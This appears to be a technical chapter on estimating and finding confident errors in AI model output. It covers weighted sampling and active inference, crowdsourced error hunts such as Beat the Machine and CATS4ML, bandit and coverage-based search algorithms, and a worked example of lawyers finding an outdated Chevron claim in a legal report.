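Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine unequal probabilities with a model's predictions. Their estimate starts from a prediction for every segment and uses the checks to correct the total:

estimated error rate = (1/N) × Σ [f + (Y − f) × C/q]

The sum runs over all segments. For each one, f is the predicted value, Y is 1 if the segment is wrong and 0 if it is right, and C is 1 if someone checked it and 0 otherwise.

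Take the 800 low-risk claims, with a stated chance of error of 2% each. The predictions add up to 16 errors. With a q of 0.2, the checkers find on average 8 false claims and 152 true ones, so the correction is

(8 × 0.98 − 152 × 0.02) / 0.2 = 24

and the total is 40. The 24 are the errors due to overconfidence, which the predictions alone would have missed.

Good predictions make the estimate more precise. For a fixed report, its variance is

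(1/N²) × Σ (Y − f)² × (1/q − 1)

so a segment adds little if its prediction is close to the truth. A confident error has a prediction near 0 and a true value of 1, so the predictions hardly help with it. With a q of 0.01, using the 2% predictions lowers the standard deviation only from 6.3 to 6.2 points. A clean sample of eight claims also cancels the 16 predicted errors and brings the estimate back to 6%.

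To choose the probabilities, Zrnic and Candès minimise this variance for a given number of checks. The ideal q is proportional to the typical size of the prediction's error, which nobody knows in advance, so they use the model's uncertainty instead. For a yes-or-no question, the uncertainty is

u = 2 × min(p, 1 − p)

where p is the model's probability that the answer is yes. If the question is whether a claim is false, a claim with a p of 0.5 has an uncertainty of 1 and one with a p of 0.01 has an uncertainty of 0.02, so the first is 50 times as likely to get a check.

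This rule differs from triage in how it treats claims that are probably false. A claim with a p of 0.99 also has an uncertainty of 0.02, and checking it would barely change the estimated total. Triage would put it at the top of the queue because it is almost certainly false and needs correcting. A team that wants to correct errors as well as count them can check all of its riskiest claims and apply the rule only to the rest.

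Zrnic and Candès tested active inference on survey, census and protein data. In one test, they estimated the share of Americans who approved of Joe Biden's political messaging after the 2020 election, using a model that predicted each person's answer from their background. Active inference needed over 85% fewer answers than an ordinary random sample for an equally narrow interval. Most of that reduction came from the predictions, since a random sample that also used them needed only about a third more answers than active inference. Choosing whom to ask helped much more on census data, where active inference needed over 60% fewer answers than random selection using the same predictions. In these tests, the intervals contained the true value about as often as intended.

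The savings depend on uncertainty being high where the predictions are wrong, and confident errors violate that assumption. In another test, Zrnic and Candès trained the survey model on only ten answers. Choosing people by the model's uncertainty then worked worse than choosing them at random, until the model learned from new answers as they came in.

### A floor under every probability

The simplest protection is to mix the risk-based rule with random selection. Zrnic and Candès use

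mixed q = (1 − τ) × risk-based q + τ × (budget / number of segments)

where τ, between 0 and 1, is the share of random selection. They set it to 0.5 when they have no past data for tuning it. With 200 checks for 1,000 claims, every claim then has a q of at least 0.1, so no single error can add more than one percentage point to a weighted count. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference*, give random selection a share of 0.3, which would make the floor 0.06.

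Koomullil tested a floor using records of the stated purposes of grants to US universities. The study estimated how much of the money went to research from language models' predictions and a sample of human labels. Choosing texts by predicted error worked well when the predictions were calibrated, but otherwise did worse than favouring texts that covered more money. Intervals were also too narrow when some sampling probabilities were close to zero. A floor improved the intervals and reduced, but didn't remove, the harm from poor calibration.

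A floor also doesn't guarantee that choosing by risk beats choosing at random. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method that picks each item from everything still unlabelled and updates its predictions as labels arrive. The method requires a floor, but in some tests across eight datasets, the extra adaptation made its estimates less precise than those of simpler methods. Wu and colleagues also found that their first formula sometimes underestimated the variance with small budgets, so they added a correction that widens the intervals.

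### The robust version

A fixed floor takes no account of how good the uncertainty scores are. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, use some of the budget to find out. In most of their tests, the method works as follows:

1. Collect an initial set of labels, which count towards the budget.
2. Train a model on them to estimate how large the prediction error is for each item.
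3. Consider a range of sampling rules between the risk-based one and uniform random sampling.
4. Choose the rule with the lowest estimated variance, assuming that the error estimates may themselves be wrong by a certain amount.

The range usually follows what they call the geometric path:

new q ∝ (risk-based q)^(1−ρ) × (uniform q)^ρ

where ρ is 0 for the risk-based rule and 1 for uniform sampling. If a claim has a risk-based q of 0.001 and the uniform q is 0.1, a ρ of 0.5 gives 0.01 before rescaling to the budget. A q of zero stays at zero unless ρ is 1, so a team with a hard cut-off has to add a floor first.

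The fourth step assumes the worst case within a limit on how far off the error estimates could be. Cross-validation sets that limit by testing each setting on labels held back from training. Poor error estimates lead to a wide limit, which moves ρ closer to uniform sampling.

Li and colleagues compare methods by effective sample size, the number of labels that uniform sampling would need for the same precision. In a constructed example with 7,000 items and 1,400 labels, the score underestimated the typical error by half in one region and overestimated it somewhat elsewhere.

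| Sampling rule | Effective sample size | Change from uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1,400 | 0% |
| Risk-based | 1,213 | −13.3% |
| Robust | 1,491 | +6.5% |

They also ran 500 trials on each of several real datasets. On the election survey, risk-based sampling with a poorly trained model was less precise than uniform sampling and varied much more from trial to trial. The robust version beat both. In three further tests, GPT-4o labelled texts for political leaning, politeness or misinformation and stated its confidence in each label. Sampling by that confidence often gave wide intervals because the model was overconfident. The robust version was essentially never worse than either alternative and was sometimes much better.

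The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results may suggest, because it applies only to large samples and requires the method to find the best ρ. Li and colleagues also warn that a poorly chosen limit on the error estimates can leave the rule too close to uniform sampling or too far from it.

The second step is especially hard when confident errors are rare. An initial random sample of 50 from the 800 low-risk claims would contain only two or three of the 40 false ones on average, and about 7% of the time it would contain none. The error model would learn little from so few examples about which kinds of claim need more checks. For a single report, a generous fixed floor is probably safer. The robust method makes more sense for a team that can pool labels from many similar reports and collect new ones when the material changes, since risk scores often fail on new data.

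### What to record when selecting claims

A later analyst can't reconstruct the weights from a list of checked claims and verdicts. At the time of selection, the team should save:

- the inclusion probability of every segment, including those that nobody checks
- the risk score and any prediction for every segment, with the version of the software that produced them
- the method of the draw, such as whether it selected claims independently, took a fixed number or took several from one document, along with the code and random seed
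- the planned number of checks and the rule for stopping
- the list of selected segments, with space for a verdict on each or the reason for not reaching one
- a separate mark for any segment that someone adds because of a complaint or a hunch

The team should correct errors in the added segments but count those errors in the estimate only if the draw also selected the segments. Checkers should record why they skip a segment, because skipping changes the real probability that a segment is checked. If they give up on a quarter of the selected low-risk claims because they can't find a source, the low-risk claims they do check have too little weight in the estimate. Raising those weights would fix this only if the skipped claims were wrong as often as the checked ones, and a claim without a source may well be wrong more often.

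For some selection methods, the probabilities are too complicated to calculate directly. *Adaptive Sequential Surveillance of Infectious Diseases Under Limited Sampling Capacity* (2026) estimates them by simulating the draw many times and counting how often it selects each location. A team can do the same if it has saved the code and the scores. Small probabilities need many repetitions. A claim with a q of 0.01 would be selected about 10 times in 1,000 draws, give or take 3, so its weight could easily be off by 30%. With 10,000 draws, the error would be about 10%.

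The same disease study caps very large weights, which makes the estimate vary less but brings back some of the bias. If the team with a q of 0.01 counted each confident error as 20 instead of 100, its estimate would average 6.8% instead of 10%. The team should therefore save the original weights as well as the capped ones.

With these records, the analyst can add up 1/q over all checked claims, true and false. The total should be close to the number of claims in the report, allowing for sampling variation. A large gap suggests that the recorded probabilities are wrong. The analyst should also look at the largest weight and at how many low-risk claims the checkers read. If one more error would have moved the estimate from 6% to 16%, the team needs more checks before it reports a rate.

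## Asking people to find confident errors

A random sample shows roughly how many errors a team has missed, but it contains few examples of any one kind of error. Suppose the 1,000-claim report is about US administrative law, and 6 of its 40 unchecked errors come from one outdated rule. The Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision required courts to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, until the Court overruled it in June 2024. A model that learned mostly from text written during those forty years could state the old rule as current, with high confidence, throughout the report.

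A random sample of 200 of the 800 unchecked claims would contain 1.5 of the six errors on average, and two or more slightly less than half the time. Checkers who see only one could easily take it for an isolated mistake, correct it and leave the other five. An administrative lawyer would know about the change and could look for it directly.

Random checks are even less useful when errors are very rare. Less than 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech, according to Attenberg and colleagues. If software classifies 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones correctly, a team would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that the software had missed. It would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that the software had wrongly flagged.

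### Beat the Machine

Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people to look for the software's mistakes. They tested two classifiers that keep advertisements off unsuitable web pages, one for hate speech and one for adult content. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, submitted pages they expected the software to get wrong. Other people then judged the pages.

The first versions of the task didn't work well. Workers waited between a few minutes and a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers began showing them the software's classification immediately. The workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the software had flagged, because these were easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Some cheated by submitting random pages and always claiming that the software was wrong.

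The researchers therefore split the work into two tasks, one for each direction of error. In the task for missed hate speech, the system could immediately reject any page that the software already rated as clearly hateful.

They also changed the pay. Workers received 1 cent for the basic task and a bonus of up to 50 cents for a confirmed error, depending on the software's confidence. A hateful page that the software rated harmless with 100% confidence earned the full bonus, while one rated harmless with 75% confidence earned proportionally less. A longer version of the study appeared in 2015. *So You've Built a Machine Learning Model… Now What?* (Provost, 2017) gives a starker rule, with $1 for a page the machine misclassifies and a tenth of a cent for one it already classifies correctly.

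The 2011 experiments compared workers' submissions with a random sample containing equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence. Such a sample finds more errors than a plain random one because it includes more pages on which the software is unsure. For hate speech, the software had misclassified 27% of the workers' submissions, compared with 9% of the sampled pages. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the software had rated the page harmless with 100% confidence. Most errors in the sample were on pages where the software was nearly undecided.

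These percentages leave out the time workers spent searching. A worker might have looked at dozens of pages before submitting one, so the results don't show that searching takes less time per error found than sampling.

Attenberg and colleagues also tested whether the errors formed patterns. They trained a new classifier only on the errors that workers had found, to separate the hateful pages that the software had passed from the harmless ones it had flagged. It did well on errors held back from training, so the errors shared recognisable features. A classifier trained on the sampled errors did less well, and neither classifier worked on the other's errors, so searching and sampling had found different kinds of mistake. Some of the similarity could come from the workers, since people who use the same search terms will submit similar pages. Even so, software that fails on many similar pages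 has a systematic fault.

### Showing people how the software decides

Workers in Beat the Machine had to guess what would fool the software. Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, gave them a hint in the form of a short rule that approximates the classifier's confident decisions. For film reviews, such a rule might be that a review containing "best" but not "bad" is positive. The worker sees a review that fits the rule and does one of three things:

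- reports an error, if the review is actually negative
- rewrites a positive review so that it becomes negative but still fits the rule, for instance "The best part was the end credits"
- rejects the review, if no such rewriting seems possible

Vandenhof and Law tested this on film reviews, food reviews and text messages. They gave one point for each confident error found and subtracted a fixed amount for each action. Their method outscored Lakkaraju and colleagues' search algorithm by 67.5% on film reviews, 32.1% on food reviews and 68.5% on text messages.

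Showing searchers the rule helped a great deal with food reviews and text messages but not with film reviews, where the rules were wrong too often to be of much use. Their precision was only 60.7%, so about four in ten of the reviews that fitted a rule were not ones that the classifier confidently rated positive.

The comparison favoured the workers in one respect, because they could write new texts while the algorithm could only choose from existing ones. The researchers had also removed part of the training data to make sure there were enough confident errors to find, so the gains are weak evidence of how many such errors a classifier makes in ordinary use.

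### Natural images in CATS4ML

People can rewrite a short text in a minute, but *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (Han, Dong and Demartini, 2021) argues that it is unrealistic to ask them to produce images that a classifier gets wrong. Google's CATS4ML challenge instead asked people to search an existing collection for such images. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) explains that the challenge used unaltered images because they show how a model fails from day to day better than doctored images, which show how an attacker could fool it.

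From January to April 2021, entrants searched for mistakes involving 23 labels, such as "bird", "canoe" and "nurse", in Open Images, a collection of about nine million images with mostly machine-assigned labels. An entry scored if human raters confirmed it and their votes disagreed with the average score of several models. In an early version of the results paper, Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo (2023) report that eight of the ten entrants came from universities, and that a public leaderboard ranked them by the number of errors they found.

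*Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest results. The ten entrants submitted 10,668 different pairs of an image and a label. For 38.5% of these, fewer than two thirds of the raters agreed on whether the label was right. Of the other 6,564 pairs, 72.8% caused a mistake by at least one of six models, and 10.8% by all six. So only 45% of all the pairs caused a clear mistake by at least one model. The counts include low-confidence mistakes, so not all of them are confident errors.

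Raters blamed a visual similarity, such as a bat that looks like a bird, for 55% of the 710 pairs that all six models got wrong. They blamed an unusual depiction for 33% and a misleading background for 30%. Raters could give more than one reason for each pair.

Entrants spread their effort unevenly across labels. "Bird" accounted for 26% of the entries, with 2,781 pairs, while "nurse" had 45. Parrish and colleagues suggest this happened because the collection contained many birds, birds were easy to browse for, and entrants knew many ways a bird can appear. A leaderboard that counts errors also gives entrants no reason to move on from a label that keeps yielding errors.

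### From single finds to patterns

A list of errors is less useful than a description of what the errors have in common. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) points out that Beat the Machine collected individual errors but didn't combine them into patterns. The paper defines a systematic failure as a group of cases that share a meaningful feature and that a system gets wrong significantly more often than cases in general. One report can't show that a failure is systematic, whereas one bug report is often enough to fix ordinary software.

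Cabrera and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to describe in a sentence why an image classifier had failed. They had also tried short tags, but these left out details such as what a person was doing. Their program, Deblinder, groups similar descriptions so a developer can propose a pattern and test it on more images. Ten AI practitioners used it on a classifier that detects glasses in photographs. The classifier was over 99% accurate, but the practitioners found consistent failures, and retraining it on more images of the kinds it got wrong improved it.

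In *Towards Hybrid Human-AI Workflows for Unknown Unknown Detection*, Liu, Guerra and colleagues (2020) had people identify patterns in confident errors, then trained a second classifier to look for more examples in unlabelled data. Cabrera and colleagues note that this approach needs a classifier for each concept, and that these classifiers are often hard to build.

In *What Should You Know?*, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022) asked people what a model should have noticed. Their system, Scalpel-HS, works on photographs of rooms. One worker lists the objects that identify the room, such as the oven in a kitchen. Another names the objects in the parts of the image that most influenced the model, such as a chair and the ceiling. Comparing the two lists gives a pattern, such as the model mistaking kitchens for conference rooms when it overlooks the oven. Software then flags similar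 images that the model classified with high confidence.

The table compares four ways of finding confident errors in eight tests, which covered two image collections, two models and two types of error. A perfect F1 is 1.

| Method | F1 across the eight tests |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.11–0.28 |
| Least certain images first | 0.19–0.33 |
| Lakkaraju and colleagues' algorithm | 0.34–0.60 |
| Scalpel-HS | 0.48–0.79 |

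Ordinary triage, which chooses the least certain images first, was only a little better than random choice at finding confident errors. For one of the two models, Scalpel-HS found over 60% of the confident errors in one collection and 42% in the other, using workers' descriptions of 300 images.

Much of that reach came from the software. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues report that the human tasks raised precision by 26% and recall, the share of errors found, by 10%, so people helped mainly by reducing false alarms. The researchers also created most of the errors themselves by removing certain objects from the training images. Errors with a single planted cause are probably easier to describe than natural ones.

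### A search of the legal report

These designs can be adapted to a long report. The team with the report on administrative law should ask people who work in the field and follow changes in it to look for errors. Ipeirotis, who co-wrote Beat the Machine, said in an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science that his team did something similar for a system that detects misconduct in financial institutions. They asked independent financial analysts to think of cases that nobody had caught yet. Two or three lawyers with different specialities would be better than one, since each will look first in the areas they know best.

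Before reading the report, each lawyer should list what a correct one must include, much as the workers did for Scalpel-HS. A list of important recent decisions would include the 2024 ruling that ended *Chevron*, so checking the report against the list would reveal whether that ruling was missing.

The lawyers then receive the whole report with its sources and with the unchecked claims marked. People checking a random sample shouldn't see the risk scores, but people searching for confident errors need to know where those errors could be. The team can give them a plain description of the claims with low risk scores, for example "claims that name a famous case and contain no words of doubt". The team should first confirm that most claims fitting the description do have low scores. A lawyer can then look for a false claim that fits, such as one about *Chevron*, which is among the most famous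 cases in the field.

A few cents per find won't attract lawyers, so the team would pay them by the hour and add a bonus for confirmed errors in the unchecked part. The bonus should be largest for the first example of a new pattern. If every error paid the same amount, a lawyer would earn more by listing six repetitions of the *Chevron* mistake than by finding two unrelated mistakes.

Suppose a lawyer finds the sentence "Courts must accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute." A second lawyer, who earns nothing from the find, should check it against the Supreme Court's ruling before the team pays the bonus. The second lawyer also needs the option to answer "unclear", because CATS4ML's raters had no clear view on more than a third of the entries.

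Raters should be asked whether the claim is true, not whether the model was right. CATS4ML's organisers asked one group of raters whether a label applied and another group whether the machine was right. The groups' collective verdicts differed on 35.8% of the 8,326 image-label pairs tested. In nearly all of these cases, one group's verdict was "ambiguous". The wording may not be the only cause, since the raters were also different.

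Next, the first lawyer describes the pattern in a sentence: "The report states as current law that courts must defer to agencies on ambiguous statutes." Software searches the unchecked claims for "Chevron", "defer", "ambiguous statute" and similar phrases, and a language model looks for paraphrases. Suppose this produces 23 more claims. The lawyer reads them all and finds 4 errors. The other 19 are correct, for example because they describe what a court decided in 1995.

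Four of these 23 claims (17%) were wrong, compared with about 5% of claims in the unchecked part as a whole. The 17% excludes the error that prompted the search, because that claim was already known to be wrong. If these claims were no worse than average, four or more errors would turn up less than 3% of the time, so the pattern is probably real.

The search has found five of the six errors. The last one is a prediction that a new emissions regulation will survive a court challenge. It contains none of the search terms, but it depends on the old rule. To find it, the lawyer has to trace which conclusions rest on the five false claims. Correcting all six reduces the errors in the unchecked part from 40 to 34.

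The team should also search the 200 claims its checkers have already read, since a checker who didn't know about the ruling could have approved the same mistake. It can save the description and run the search on later reports, or set a fixed rule that every claim about deference to agencies goes to a lawyer.

One confident error can also suggest others. *Chevron* was overruled, so the lawyers could look for other overruled decisions, repealed statutes and expired deadlines. A language model could help list these. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) describes a related method, in which crowdworkers or a language model find confident errors in text classification, extrapolate to similar errors and write new training examples for both the original and the similar errors.

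### Limits of a paid search

A search doesn't produce an error rate. The lawyer could have found the same six errors whether the unchecked part contained 34 others or 340. The 27% from Beat the Machine is a share of the pages that workers chose to submit, so it doesn't mean that the software was wrong about 27% of hateful pages. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, since the searchers may have looked in the wrong places or stopped early. To estimate how many errors remain, the team still needs a random sample.

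People also look where they already expect trouble. A lawyer who knows about *Chevron* will search for it but may never check the report's population figures. Experts are therefore good at finding confident errors, but less reliable at finding kinds of error nobody has thought of. A random sample can turn up a mistake no searcher imagined. In Beat the Machine, the two methods found different kinds of error, which is a good reason to use both.

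Paying people to find errors can lead them to submit odd cases that never occur in practice. A worker in Contradict the Machine could earn a reward for a review that no customer would write. The team can largely avoid this by paying only for errors in reports it has produced. If it also lets searchers write their own prompts, it should record the errors found this way separately and check whether real users ask anything similar.

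These experiments measured success rates on classifiers of web pages, short texts and images. An expert may need an hour to confirm that a claim in a long report is false, whereas CATS4ML's raters spent about six seconds on each image. A team should therefore run a small trial, record the hours spent and the confirmed patterns found, and compare the time required with that for checking more claims at random.

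## Searching confident outputs by algorithm

People who search for confident errors rely on their own ideas about where to look. An algorithm can instead use the results of earlier checks to choose the next output for a person to check. It starts with a large set of confident outputs and a fixed number of human checks, and the purpose is to find groups of similar errors.

### Groups as arms of a bandit

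Lakkaraju and colleagues published the first such algorithm. It needs only a classifier's answers and their confidence, not its training data or inner workings. The user names a class in which mistakes are serious, for example "cat", and the algorithm searches the items the classifier assigned to that class with a confidence above 0.65.

The method assumes that confident errors cluster, like those of the classifier that took white dogs for cats, so one error is a reason to check similar items. The search has four steps:

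1. Software groups the items. It lists common combinations of features, such as "contains 'plot' but not 'boring'", and chooses a set of them that covers every item. It favours short descriptions, and groups whose items resemble each other in features and confidence but differ from those in other groups.
2. A person checks one random item from each group.
3. The algorithm gives each group a score, which is the average reward from its checks plus a bonus for having had few checks.
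4. A person checks a random item from the group with the highest score. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the budget runs out.

Steps 2 to 4 treat the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to divide a limited number of plays between trying them out and using the one that has paid best. In the search, each group is a machine, or arm, and checking an item is a play.

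The reward for a check is

utility = (1 if the item is wrong, otherwise 0) − γ × cost

where the cost of the check lies between 0 and 1. Lakkaraju and colleagues set γ to 0.2. For text, the cost rises with length. For images it is always 1, so a wrong image earns 0.8 and a correct one loses 0.2.

A group's score is

average utility + √(2 × ln N / n)

where N is the number of checks so far and n is the number in that group. The algorithm also allows for groups running out of errors, since nobody checks the same item twice. It gives each past result a weight equal to the number of items now left in the group divided by the number left at the time of that check. A result from when 40 items remained counts half once only 20 remain.

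### Three groups and 30 checks

Suppose a team sorts the confident claims in a legal report into three large groups: current rules, court rulings and background facts. Every second claim it checks about current rules is false. Among the court rulings, only the fifth one checked is false, and the background facts are all true. The team ignores cost and the adjustment for shrinking groups, and breaks ties in the order listed.

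| Checks so far | Current rules | Court rulings | Background facts | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 of 1 false, score 1.48 | 0 of 1 false, score 1.48 | 0 of 1 false, score 1.48 | Current rules |
| 12 | 3 of 6 false, score 1.41 | 0 of 3 false, score 1.29 | 0 of 3 false, score 1.29 | Current rules |
| 20 | 5 of 11 false, score 1.19 | 1 of 5 false, score 1.29 | 0 of 4 false, score 1.22 | Court rulings |
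| 30 | 8 of 17 false | 1 of 7 false | 0 of 6 false | |

After 20 checks, the court rulings score 1/5 + √(2 × ln 20 / 5) = 1.29 and get the next check, although current rules have a much higher error rate. The square-root term is a bonus that makes up the difference because the team has checked fewer rulings. By the end, the team has found nine errors, compared with the six it would have found with ten checks in each group.

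A group rarely has half its claims wrong, so this example makes the method look better than it usually would. Suppose the 800 unchecked claims of the 1,000-claim report fall into groups of 100, 300 and 400, with 20, 12 and 8 false claims. The error rates are then 20%, 4% and 2%. After ten checks in a group, the bonus is about 0.82, more than four times the largest difference between these rates. The algorithm would therefore spread its 30 checks almost evenly, at roughly 13, 9 and 8, and find about three errors. Checking 30 claims at random would find 1.5 on average, and checking ten per group would find 2.6. Most of the gain comes from giving the smallest group, which has the highest error rate, as many checks as the larger ones, and a team can do that without a bandit algorithm.

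A smaller bonus would move checks to the bad group sooner but make an unlucky start more harmful. If 20% of a group's claims are false, there is an 11% chance that ten checks will find no errors.

### Tests on reviews and pet pictures

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four datasets and allowed it to check 20% of the confident items in each:

- 10,000 snippets from film reviews, which the classifier sorted into positive and negative
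- 10,000 sentences about films, which it sorted into subjective and objective
- 50,000 Amazon reviews, with a classifier trained on electronics and tested on books
- 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs, with a classifier trained only on black dogs and on cats that weren't black

They first used entropy to measure how strongly the errors were concentrated in a few groups. Entropy is zero if all errors are in one group and highest if every group has the same number of errors. It was 32% to 37% lower than for random groups of the same sizes, so the grouping captured some of the pattern but far from all of it.

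They then compared search rules by regret, which is the reward a search loses by not always choosing the group with the highest expected reward. Their bandit had the lowest regret on three of the four datasets, but a standard bandit that gives recent results more weight did slightly better on the Amazon reviews. The complete method also beat random selection, a rule that checked the least confident items first, and two rules that chose the items least like the training data.

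In the pet pictures, the algorithm checked white chihuahuas until none were left and made few checks on white cats, which were in the classifier's training pictures. But the researchers had created this pattern by removing other dogs from the training pictures. They also removed groups of examples from the two film datasets. Only the test on Amazon reviews used a classifier whose errors came from a change of material rather than deliberate gaps in the training data.

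### Rewarding errors that represent many items

If a search is scored by how many errors it finds, the tenth misclassified white chihuahua counts as much as the first. In *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, Bansal and Weld (2018) object that such a score gives no extra credit for finding a new kind of error or for showing how far a known kind extends, and that it treats errors on rare and common kinds of items alike. In their test on pet pictures, the first errors that an ideal bandit algorithm found were mostly pictures of similar tabby cats near a cage.

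They propose rewarding a set of errors for how well it represents the items being searched:

utility = Σ c × (similarity to the nearest error found)

The sum runs over all these items, and c is the classifier's confidence in each. Similarity falls from 1 towards 0 as two items become less alike.

Suppose a search covers ten claims, each with a confidence of 0.9. Six are about deference to agencies and four are about filing deadlines. For simplicity, let the similarity be 0.8 within a topic and 0.1 between topics. If the first error found is about deference, it adds 0.9 × (6 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.1) = 4.68 to the reward. A second error about deference adds nothing, because no claim gets closer to a known error. A second error about deadlines would instead add 0.9 × 4 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 2.52. If the reward only counted errors, either second error would add the same amount.

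Finding the best possible set is computationally intractable, so Bansal and Weld use a greedy search. At each step it picks the item with the highest product of two numbers: the estimated chance that the item is wrong, and the utility it would add if it were. The chance starts from the classifier's confidence, and the search updates it for each group:

estimated chance = (λ × starting chance + errors found) / (λ + checks made)

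With a starting chance of 10%, a λ of 2 and three errors in four checks, the new estimate is 3.2 / 6 = 53%.

On versions of the same four datasets, the greedy search achieved 24% to 46% more utility than the bandit. It reached 48% to 74% of the utility of a greedy search run with the errors already identified. Bansal and Weld acknowledge that the advantage over the bandit is unsurprising, because the bandit is designed to find many errors rather than varied ones.

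More seriously, Maurer and Bennette found that checking the least confident items first achieved higher coverage than the search on all four datasets, the opposite of what Bansal and Weld had reported. They ran the search on 1,000 random samples from each dataset, with 100 checks per run. The utility formula uses the confidence of the items near an error but not the confidence of the error itself. A search can therefore achieve high utility by finding many errors just above the 0.65 threshold, where they are easiest to find.

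### More errors than expected

Even varied errors may be only the expected ones, such as five among 100 claims at a calibrated confidence of 95%. Maurer and Bennette therefore divide the number of errors found by the number that the stated confidence predicts:

discovery ratio = errors found / Σ (1 − confidence)

The sum is over the checked items. In 100 checks, 30 errors at 70% confidence give a ratio of 1, as do 5 errors at 95%. Fifteen errors at 95% give a ratio of 3, even though that search found half as many errors as the one at 70%.

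A ratio above 1 doesn't prove that a model is overconfident in general. Suppose half of the claims at 95% confidence come from a group that is right 90% of the time and half from a group that is always right. The confidence is calibrated on average, but a search that concentrates on the worse group will have a ratio of about 2. The team would still want to find that group. Calculating the ratio also requires a stated probability of error. A raw consistency score isn't a probability, so a team would have to convert it into one using claims people have already checked.

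Maurer and Bennette designed a search that gives a larger reward for a more confident error. The reward is ln(1/(1 − confidence)), which is 3.0 at a confidence of 95% and about 1.05 at 65%. The search's score is the total reward minus the average distance between each item and the nearest error found, which encourages variety. On the pet pictures, its typical discovery ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit. On the two film datasets, where most of the overconfidence was just above the threshold, all the methods did about equally well.

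### Adversarial distances

A search can also look for confident answers that are unusually fragile. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, measure how much they have to alter an image before a classifier changes its answer. They suspected that some confident answers depend on superficial features, such as a light background, and that small changes would overturn these answers more easily. The method works as follows:

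1. Software alters each image until the classifier changes its answer, then reduces the alteration as far as it can while keeping the new answer.
2. It calculates the average change per pixel.
3. It fits a curve showing how large a change images at each level of confidence usually need.
4. It subtracts the usual change from the actual one. The result is the image's adversarial distance.
5. People check the images with the lowest distances.

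The first four steps need no human labels, so the whole budget goes to step 5.

Bennette and colleagues tested three classifiers, each with a different fault. The training data for the first contained no black cats. The second was trained to classify faces in colour photographs but tested on grey ones. The third, which classified shoes, was trained for too long and overfitted. The researchers calibrated each classifier on separate images, then ran each search 1,000 times, checking 50 of 2,000 confidently classified images each time.

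On the cat and dog pictures, the adversarial search had found about four times the expected number of errors after 20 checks, while the other methods had found almost exactly the expected number. After 50 checks, it had still found more than twice the expected number. The first six errors were mainly dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, which pointed to the fault in the training data. On the faces, even the other methods found nearly twice the expected number of errors, because the classifier was overconfident about grey photographs in general.

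The advantage shrinks as the search goes on because it checks the most fragile images first. Checking the least confident images found more errors in total, so Bennette and colleagues' method is better for finding surprising errors, but not for removing as many errors as possible. The method has no exact counterpart for text, because changing one word can make a true claim false, while a picture of a dog still shows a dog after a few pixels change.

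Their results also weaken one of Bansal and Weld's worries, because all the searches, including the bandit, spread their checks about equally widely over the images. But this measure included every checked image, right or wrong, so it doesn't show that the errors were equally varied.

### What to group in a language model's output

The features that predict a language model's errors on a claim are less obvious than the colours in a picture or the words in a review. How well known the subject is helped surprisingly little in a test by Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), though it seems a natural choice. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and English, with eight answers to each question. It counted a fact as unknown to a model if fewer than a quarter of that model's answers were right. Even among the most popular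 tenth of the subjects, every model failed to know at least 58% of the facts.

Another model's failures were a better predictor. When one model didn't know a fact, a model from a different family didn't know it either in 76% to 99% of cases, which was 4 to 22 percentage points above the second model's rate for all facts. A team could therefore group claims by whether they resemble questions that other models have failed. But models don't always make a confident error when they don't know a fact. Llama-3.1-8B expressed doubt about 51.5% of the facts it didn't know in Arabic, but only 5.0% of the facts it didn't know in English.

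*FailureScope* (2026) also found it more useful to group failures by which models failed a task than by the task's wording. It grouped 1,253 hard tasks using the results of 18 models. The groups were much clearer than chance would produce but overlapped heavily. Their silhouette score, which measures how well groups separate and has a maximum of 1, was 0.14. One group of 278 tasks had to be split again.

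*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) groups errors by how the model failed. A language model describes how each wrong answer differs from the right one, and software groups the errors using both the description and the question. Grouping by question alone would put a misread date and a faulty calculation together if both questions were about chemistry.

A team can't use such a grouping to choose its first checks, because nobody knows how a claim is wrong before checking it. The first groups have to be based on what is known in advance, such as the subject, type of claim, kind of source and risk score. Once the checks have found some errors, the team can form new groups based on what those errors have in common.

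### Finding evidence for each check

Checking a claim about a court ruling or a drug dose requires outside evidence, so some checks take far longer than others. A team could make the bandit's utility penalize expected look-up time, but the search may then check too few of the claims that are hardest to verify.

Many automated searches avoid the problem by generating questions whose answers are already available. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) starts with 40 random Wikipedia paragraphs. GPT-4o writes questions and answers from each paragraph, including rephrased versions. If the tested model gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, the software retrieves similar paragraphs and repeats the process. It stops searching from a paragraph if the similar paragraphs produce few errors.

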